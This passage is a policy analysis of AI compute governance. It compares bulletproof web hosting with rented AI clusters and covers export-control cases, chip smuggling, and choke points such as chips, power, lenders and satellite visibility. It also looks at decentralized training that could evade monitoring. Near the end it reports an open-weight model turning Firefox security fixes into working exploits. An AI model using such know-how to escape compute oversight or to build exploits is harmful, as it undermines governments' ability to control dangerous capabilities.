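Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its investigators have looked for breaches of its own laws. In Megaspeed's case, they suspect false declarations involving servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November 2026 that the investigation was continuing.

In a separate case in early 2025, an anonymous tip led police to Dell and Supermicro servers that companies in Singapore had sent on to Malaysia, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that February. Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists further charges in July 2026 against four people and four companies, including Aperia Cloud Services. A court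 has yet to decide on these allegations.

Fraud law can apply to a company that lies to its supplier about who will use the servers, but it is little help when the supplier never asks.

#### What is established about Jensen Huang

Megaspeed became widely known because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2026 newspapers reported that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. He resigned on 12 November. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), but *US blacklists Megaspeed* reports that he had admitted to affairs with her and others. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, under pressure from President Trump. Congress has since questioned him about the reported affair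 and export controls, according to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*.

The spying allegation remains unproven. China calls it groundless, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated Alice Huang for links to Chinese intelligence. Neither Singapore nor the United States has confirmed that a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang. No one has established that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Democratic members of Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

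The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on 16 November, about a week after the story broke. Officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed rule in a week, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject ten months earlier. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

### Rentals to large Chinese companies

Newspapers have described several deals in which a Chinese company rented chips located outside China and used them over a network. These deals were generally lawful at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported the first two cases in the table and the Financial Times reported the third, both citing people familiar with the deals.

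| Provider and location | Chinese user | Nvidia Blackwell chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | 2,304, installed by October 2025 | About $100 million for the hardware |
| Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | ByteDance, the parent of TikTok | About 36,000, planned as of March 2026 | More than $2.5 billion for the hardware |
| Datasection, Japan and Australia | Tencent, through a third party | A large share of 15,000 | More than $1.2 billion in rental contracts |

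Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than the older H100, 36,000 of them could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three months. The hardware in the first two cases cost about $43,000 and $69,000 per chip. At those prices, Megaspeed's reported $4.8 billion would have bought roughly 70,000 to 110,000 chips, though Megaspeed also offered older models and may have paid less.

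#### Indosat and INF Tech

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the server maker Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, for the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat signed a contract with INF Tech and then bought 32 racks of servers. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health, and says it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

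An identity check would have changed nothing here, because Indosat knew who its customer was. It might also have missed Fudan University's interest in the deal. Representatives of the Shanghai university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed the contract. INF Tech's founder also heads an AI institute at the university. To find out who would use its chips, a provider would have had to ask about more than the company that signed the contract.

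Aivres also has an awkward owner. Its parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Egan and Heim's ownership test for customers would have flagged Inspur if anyone had applied it to suppliers. (PC Gamer describes the chips as having made their way to China, but they were in Jakarta, and only the use of them went to INF Tech.)

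#### Aolani and ByteDance

The Malaysian project would make Aolani, a small provider, very dependent on ByteDance. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Aolani had about $100 million of hardware and planned to add $2.5 billion more for ByteDance. The new cluster would make up about 96 percent of Aolani's hardware by value. Aolani would find it very hard to refuse ByteDance anything, or to cut it off, unless it could quickly find another customer of that size.

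Aolani would formally own and run the cluster, but it was not clear who would pay for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. If ByteDance or a lender close to it financed the chips, Aolani would be less independent, because it would be closer to managing its customer's property than to renting out its own. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about developers and providers that are close partners.

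ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. Aolani told Reuters it was fully compliant, and Nvidia considered it lawful for ByteDance to use a cluster that met US export rules.

#### Datasection and Tencent

Tencent rented equipment from Datasection, a Tokyo company, through a third party, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Zuhair's *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. MaxiDed's merchants stood between criminals and hosting companies in a similar way. The difference is that Datasection's contract was worth $1.2 billion, which is too much to overlook, so the company almost certainly wondered who was ultimately using so much of its equipment.

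Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm that Tencent was a customer, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Datasection may have known about Tencent and kept the information confidential, as many companies do with their customers' names, so his answer does not show that the company failed to check.

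#### What the new rule will test

INF Tech's 2,304 chips are at least three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and the other two rentals probably exceed it by much more. If these providers are still serving their Chinese customers, they will need licences by 17 February 2027.

Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Wall Street Journal that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, went through the same regulation. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. Taken at face value, this suggests that Indosat would act as a permissive provider, obeying a rule once it exists but not adding checks of its own. Indosat might have to give up its customer to obey the new rule, however, which the old rules never required.

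Newspapers and politicians already watch all three customers closely. Reporters have much less reason to investigate a rental to an unknown European firm, and few people would leak the details. These cases are therefore better evidence of how providers treat famous Chinese companies than of how they would treat a criminal group or an obscure AI developer.

### Written policies and advertised indifference

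None of these companies is known to advertise that it ignores complaints, as bulletproof hosts do. Bulletproof hosts advertise this because criminals need to find them and want to know that their sites will stay online. A provider of large AI clusters has only a few customers and can find them through brokers or server makers. It also depends on Nvidia and on the governments that control Nvidia's exports, so it could lose its supply of chips if it advertised that it would ignore the authorities. Even Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of diverting chips, says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously".

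Of these large providers, Datasection has come closest to CyberBunker's "stay online" promise, but it is still a long way from it, because it has only refused to say publicly who its customers are.

The allegations against Virtualine suggest that a provider's published use policy reveals little about its conduct. Microsoft says it enforces its policy "when violations are detected", which leaves open how hard it looks for them. The table instead compares what companies in these cases have said they do with what is known about the outcome.

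| Company | Stated practice | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investigates suspected abuse and suspends accounts | More than 1,200 Funnull cases caught; some addresses still in Funnull's network in May 2025 |
| Microsoft | Enforces its use policy when it detects violations | Its addresses had gone from Funnull's network by May 2025 |
| Nvidia | Evaluates and clears partners before they receive shipments | Sold to Megaspeed until June 2025; has since formed an export control committee |
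| Indosat | Applies the same regulations to all foreign customers | Rented 2,304 chips to INF Tech |

The companies in the table check different things. Nvidia evaluates the partner that receives its chips, but the partner does not have to tell Nvidia who rents them afterwards. Indosat relies on what the regulations require. Amazon and Microsoft mostly respond to behaviour they can detect, such as traffic to scam sites. This approach would not help with a training run. Supporters of know-your-customer rules would most like providers to ask their largest customers what their AI models are for, but none of these companies' statements describes such a check.

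### Criminal use of AI models

Most of the records from inside bulletproof hosts end by 2020, before capable open-weight models were widely available, so they cannot show whether criminals now run AI models on such hosts. Media Land's leaked files are recent enough to show this, but Cimpanu's account of them mentions no AI models.

AI chips would also be expensive for a bulletproof host to offer. One H100 at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, ten times MaxiDed's median price for a physical server with abuse allowed. A company supplying the host could lose more from an unpaid bill, so it would have more reason to check who was renting. But a small open-weight model can run on much cheaper hardware, including a criminal's own computer, so the price of an H100 would not stop every kind of misuse.

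Criminals can also use other people's accounts with commercial AI services. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a blog post by the security company Hudson Rock, reports that malicious software had stolen more than 30,000 corporate logins connected with OpenAI. It also describes forums where sellers offer accounts that have already passed an identity check. Hudson Rock sells information about stolen logins, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Still, most criminals would plausibly prefer a stolen account to a rented chip, since the account comes with a better model and needs no technical work.

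The same post reports that US export controls on foreign access, reportedly dating from June 2026, took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The post includes what it presents as Anthropic's announcement, and predicts that AI developers will introduce bank-style identity checks and that criminals will defeat them. A security company's blog is too weak a source to establish what the government ordered or how Anthropic complied. If the report is accurate, Anthropic withdrew the models when the government demanded it, and presumably lost some revenue.

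Anthropic would still be in a different position from a company that only rents out chips. A developer that runs its own model as a service can see the requests it receives and can withdraw the model from everyone at once. The developer is also responsible for detecting anyone who misuses the service through a stolen account. The company renting it chips would see only a large, paying customer running the service it had said it would run.

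## Engineering and cost: whether an AI cluster can move as a web server can

A website can change hosts in hours because it needs very little equipment. Its owner copies the files to another server and points the domain name there, and the operators of one illegal forum at CyberBunker sometimes did this daily. Whether an AI developer could do the same depends on the work, since training a frontier model takes roughly 10,000 times as many chips as running an open-weight one.

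### A seized host beside an AI data centre

Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers in the Stark Industries case. If each server drew 500 watts and cost $5,000, both probably high estimates for cheap rental machines, 800 of them would draw 0.4 megawatts, cost $4 million and, at 40 to a rack, fill 20 racks.

Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, about 2,400 times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and data centres, puts its cost at $35.8 billion in *Colossus 2*. The owner, SpaceXAI, shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Company filings that Epoch AI cites imply that the site holds about 440,000 Nvidia chips, which would fill some 6,100 racks of 72. Each of these racks needs about 155 kilowatts, nearly eight times as much as a rack of 40 ordinary servers. An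 ordinary hosting company would therefore usually have to install new wiring and cooling to run even one.

Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had reached about 1,037 megawatts by November.

### How long 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take

How long a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Colossus 2's totals give averages per chip of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at peak, using 8-bit numbers, 2.15 kilowatts of power and a cost of $81,000. The power and cost figures include each chip's share of the network, and the cost also includes its share of the building. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet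 scale?* (2025) assumes that a large data centre achieves 30 percent of its peak speed.

| Speed achieved | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of peak | 772 days | 77 days |
| 40 percent of peak | 579 days | 58 days |
| 9 percent of peak, as planned for the Marin run | About 7 years | About 9 months |

Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford and started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 792 chips in 11 racks of 72 and should perform 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three months. The low rate may be partly because the team is using 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed of Nvidia's chips. The team also had to write its own software for dividing the model among the chips. A frontier company would probably get more out of the same hardware, but Marin's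 rate shows that 30 percent is not guaranteed.

With 1,000 chips, a developer would therefore need at least a year and a half to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and probably longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. The computing used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier models would use about 30 times as much computing by the end of a 772-day run as they did at the start.

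A developer can still train a good model on 1,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model released in January 2026. A thousand chips could perform that many operations in 45 days at 30 percent of peak speed, or in five months at Marin's rate. The chips would draw about 2 megawatts and cost about $81 million. Marin had only ten full-time staff (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), so the training would not take a large organisation.

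### Three workloads compared

Frontier developers have already passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a figure Epoch calls speculative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10<sup>27</sup> for the largest models of early 2026, based on how much power their developers had. The table uses the higher figure for frontier training and assumes a 90-day run. All three columns use Colossus 2's per-chip averages. The relocation times are rough estimates, except for the time to build a large site.

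| | Frontier training run | Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 86,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Power | About 184 megawatts | 17 kilowatts | 17 kilowatts |
| Capital cost | About $7 billion | Up to $650,000 | Up to $650,000 |
| Time to move to a rented replacement | Weeks, if any provider has enough free chips | Hours to days | Hours |
| Time to move to new hardware | Eight months to two years | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |

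The fine-tuning example comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model on 14.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about six days on one eight-chip server at 30 percent of peak speed. Larger models would need several servers or a method that adjusts only some of the parameters.

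One server can also run many of the strongest open-weight models. Another commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the memory needed for Moonshot's Kimi K2 models at 550 to 600 gigabytes, so they fit on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. The largest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is harder to fit. Announced in July 2026, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 of the 1.5 terabytes available on a server with eight newer B200 chips, leaving little memory for users' requests.

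#### What has to move

In all three cases, the developer can move its work much faster than it can move the chips. A trillion-parameter model in the middle of training takes up about 16 terabytes, including the extra data the training program needs. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that in under four hours. But the saved copy is of little use until the developer finds another 86,000 connected chips.

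Someone running an open-weight model has even less to move. The parameters of a Kimi K2 model are public, and the 600 gigabytes take about 80 minutes to download at 1 gigabit a second. If the police seize the server, the customer loses the hardware and perhaps some records, but can download the same model again. A customer who has fine-tuned a model needs a backup of the adapted version, just as a website owner needs a backup of the site.

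Building a new site for a frontier run takes much longer. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 110,000 chips running there less than eight months later, which is exceptionally fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says a one-gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build.

### The choke points of a large cluster

#### Chips

MaxiDed's merchants found servers at 394 hosting companies, and any of those companies could buy more servers from many manufacturers. A frontier developer depends mainly on Nvidia and the few other companies, such as Google, that design comparable chips. Ownership of existing chips is also concentrated, with five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

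A developer that lost its provider would still have some other places to look for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together use less than half of the world's capacity. The rest is divided among many sites and customers, so a developer could easily find eight chips there but probably not 86,000 in one network.

#### Repairs and software

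Large clusters break down often. *Agora* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips or memory caused most of the interruptions. At the same failure rate per chip, an eight-chip server would run for almost nine months between interruptions.

A cluster of this size therefore needs a steady supply of spare parts and technicians who know the equipment. If Nvidia and the server makers withdrew support, the cluster would keep running at first, but its owner would have to take parts from working machines to repair broken ones. Web hosts hardly face this problem, because they use standard parts and free software that thousands of administrators know how to maintain.

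#### Electricity

Twenty racks of ordinary servers need about as much electricity as a large supermarket, which many buildings can supply. A frontier training run that draws 184 megawatts needs its own arrangement with a utility, which can refuse the connection or cut it off. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that some sites could readily support a gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work".

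A company can generate its own power instead. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, but it still depended on others for permission and fuel.

#### Money

Bulletproof hosts need almost no capital if they rent servers only after a customer has bought them, as MaxiDed's merchants did. A provider that buys 86,000 chips needs about $7 billion before it earns anything, so unless it is very rich, it will need lenders or a customer who pays in advance.

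Lenders could be an effective choke point because their loans take several years to repay. They normally examine a borrower's contracts, and a bank bound by American or European sanctions law could not lawfully keep financing a company once the bank's government had sanctioned that company. Lenders would be less useful if the money came from a state or from the customer, as it may have in ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. They also have little influence over a developer that wants a single server, since it can pay for one out of savings.

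#### Visibility

From the outside, a criminal's server looks like any other machine in a hosting company's building, but Epoch AI can find large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment or the number of chips, and thinks about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

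Satellites show much less about what is inside a data centre. On 1 November 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu to the equivalent of 97,000 H100s. Five days later it cut the figure to 53,000, mostly because it had revised its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed. It also changed the presumed owner of the chips at another Chinese site from the operator to ByteDance, and marked this as speculative. Epoch AI lists these changes in its *AI data centers updates*. A government that wants to know who is renting a cluster, or for what, would still need the provider's records.

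Small clusters can escape notice. Epoch AI mainly looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, though its threshold is lower outside the United States. Ten thousand current chips draw about 21 megawatts, so a developer could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11 weeks at a site that Epoch AI might never examine. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked in June 2026 held only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

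### Ways around the choke points

#### Smuggled chips

According to US prosecutors, people have obtained restricted chips in large numbers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American cases since 2025 in which defendants allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds a fifth case and describes a similar pattern of legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

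In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling Chinese customers 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips each, the servers would hold 1,040 chips, more than Marin is using for its 535-billion-parameter model.

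US prosecutors allege a much larger conspiracy by people linked to Supermicro, involving $510 million of servers. At the prices reported for the Indonesian and Malaysian clusters, that sum would buy about 7,000 to 12,000 Blackwell chips, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two to three and a half months. The buyer would have to gather the chips in one place and keep them running without the manufacturer's help, and would still have at most a seventh of the number needed for a 10<sup>27</sup> run in 90 days. However, court records omit smugglers who were never caught, so the total smuggled could be considerably higher than the amount in the charges.

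Smuggling also makes the chip maker a weaker choke point, because a manufacturer can block only the buyers it recognises. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials found gaps in Nvidia's checks. In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). No court has found that it did, but if the suspicion is right, the industry's most powerful supplier has behaved like a permissive provider.

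#### Chinese-made chips

A developer in China may not need Nvidia chips. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power and a cost of $6.4 billion. The whole site could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 24 days at 30 percent of its peak speed, or in less than two months at half that rate.

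This independence is expensive for Huawei. Horinger has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and each unit of computing takes about two and a half times as much electricity and capital. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes Chinese chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for several years, though it accepts that they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

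Supply limits how many foreign customers could switch to Huawei's chips, because Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A compute provider that lost access to Nvidia would therefore be competing with Chinese companies for scarce chips. China's government could still supply a few favoured providers abroad.

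The United States could relieve China's chip shortage by allowing exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It warns that Chinese companies could then build data centres around the world.

#### Protection by a state

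Governments have more reason to protect an AI data centre than a bulletproof host. Russia gained little publicly from hosts such as Media Land, and its authorities eventually arrested Media Land's owner. Many governments regard AI computing as a national asset. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese state programme to expand national computing capacity by 2025. In the programme's first year, China already had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres.

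A supportive state can remove several choke points at once by providing land, a grid connection and loans, and by refusing to cooperate with foreign police. Satellite monitoring then makes little difference. Epoch AI can see Horinger from space, but no foreign authority can close it. Depeering would not stop a training run either, because the chips mostly communicate with each other.

The drawback for customers is that a government which has helped pay for a cluster will want a say in who uses it and can inspect the site whenever it likes. This protection is therefore most likely to benefit national companies and developers whose aims suit the government. A criminal group or an unwelcome foreign developer could be worse off there than with a careless commercial provider.

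States that rely on Nvidia, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, are also less free to protect anyone, because the United States can restrict their next shipment of chips. China is much better placed to resist such pressure, and Horinger shows that China could do so without losing all its capacity.

#### Training over several sites

Bulletproof hosts protect themselves by spreading their customers among many suppliers. AI developers can spread a training run in two ways, one much harder to detect than the other.

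A large company can train one model across several of its own data centres by linking them with fast private cables. Google trained its first Gemini model this way, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The company can then use sites with a few hundred megawatts of spare power each, so no single grid connection has to supply the whole training run. But each site is still large enough to spot, and the company still has to buy the same number of chips.

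The other way is to combine small clusters over the ordinary internet. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange their results after every step, which would be too slow over a home or office connection. In newer methods, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending a summary of the changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of 500.

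The largest completed run of this kind in early 2026 was Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March. Anyone could join, though participants were expected to have at least eight B200 chips. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time, then compressed its changes more than 146-fold before sharing them. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. Meta had released Llama 2 in 2023, so the result was almost three years behind the frontier.

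*DiLoCoX* (2025) had already demonstrated training of a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. This is good evidence that slow connections do not prevent work on large models, but weaker evidence that a group of strangers could assemble enough chips to finish training one.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly 1/200 of 10<sup>26</sup> and 1/2,000 of the estimate for the largest models of 2026. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest active network was achieving 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take three and a half years. Adding participants also wastes some computing. Going from one participant to eight lowers performance as much as cutting the computing by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times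 as much computing as a single site.

Training runs conducted over the internet have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because organisers would have to gather as many chips as a frontier run uses. It still expects models trained over the internet to limit what governments can control by monitoring large data centres.

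A training run spread over the internet would be hard to stop by seizing machines. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that others could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. But they relied on one company, Cloudflare, to store and distribute everyone's changes to the model. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the storage accounts, much as it withdrew its services from Kiwi Farms, although the organisers could presumably have moved to another storage company.

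### How well the precedent fits each workload

Bulletproof hosting is a poor precedent for frontier training. A developer that loses access to 86,000 chips has very few other places to train, and an AI compute provider that loses its suppliers can't rebuild under another name in nine days the way the bulletproof host Stark Industries did. The main exception is a provider protected by a state with its own chips. Bulletproof hosting offers little guidance on that case because no government has treated a criminal host as a strategic industry.

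Bulletproof hosting is a somewhat useful precedent for clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips. These clusters are small enough for satellites to miss but large enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and smugglers have allegedly moved comparable numbers of chips. But they cost between $81 million and $810 million, so the chip maker, landlord and funders all have good reason to ask questions. If these companies choose not to, such a cluster could probably operate for months before anyone noticed.

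The precedent fits best when a customer runs or adapts an open-weight model on one server. Almost any host could install that server, since it draws 17 kilowatts, less than a full rack of ordinary servers. Smaller models can run on cheaper machines, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A host that ignored complaints could offer these machines much as others have offered web servers, and its customers could move just as easily.

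How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and the answer varies with the test.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
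| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a longer gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. The private ones are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June 2026, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap therefore seems to be four to ten months, and is more likely to be at the longer end on unfamiliar tasks.

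Models can be dangerous well before they catch up with the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. If GLM-5.3 is about the size of GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, it would take up about 370 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a single eight-chip server could run it.
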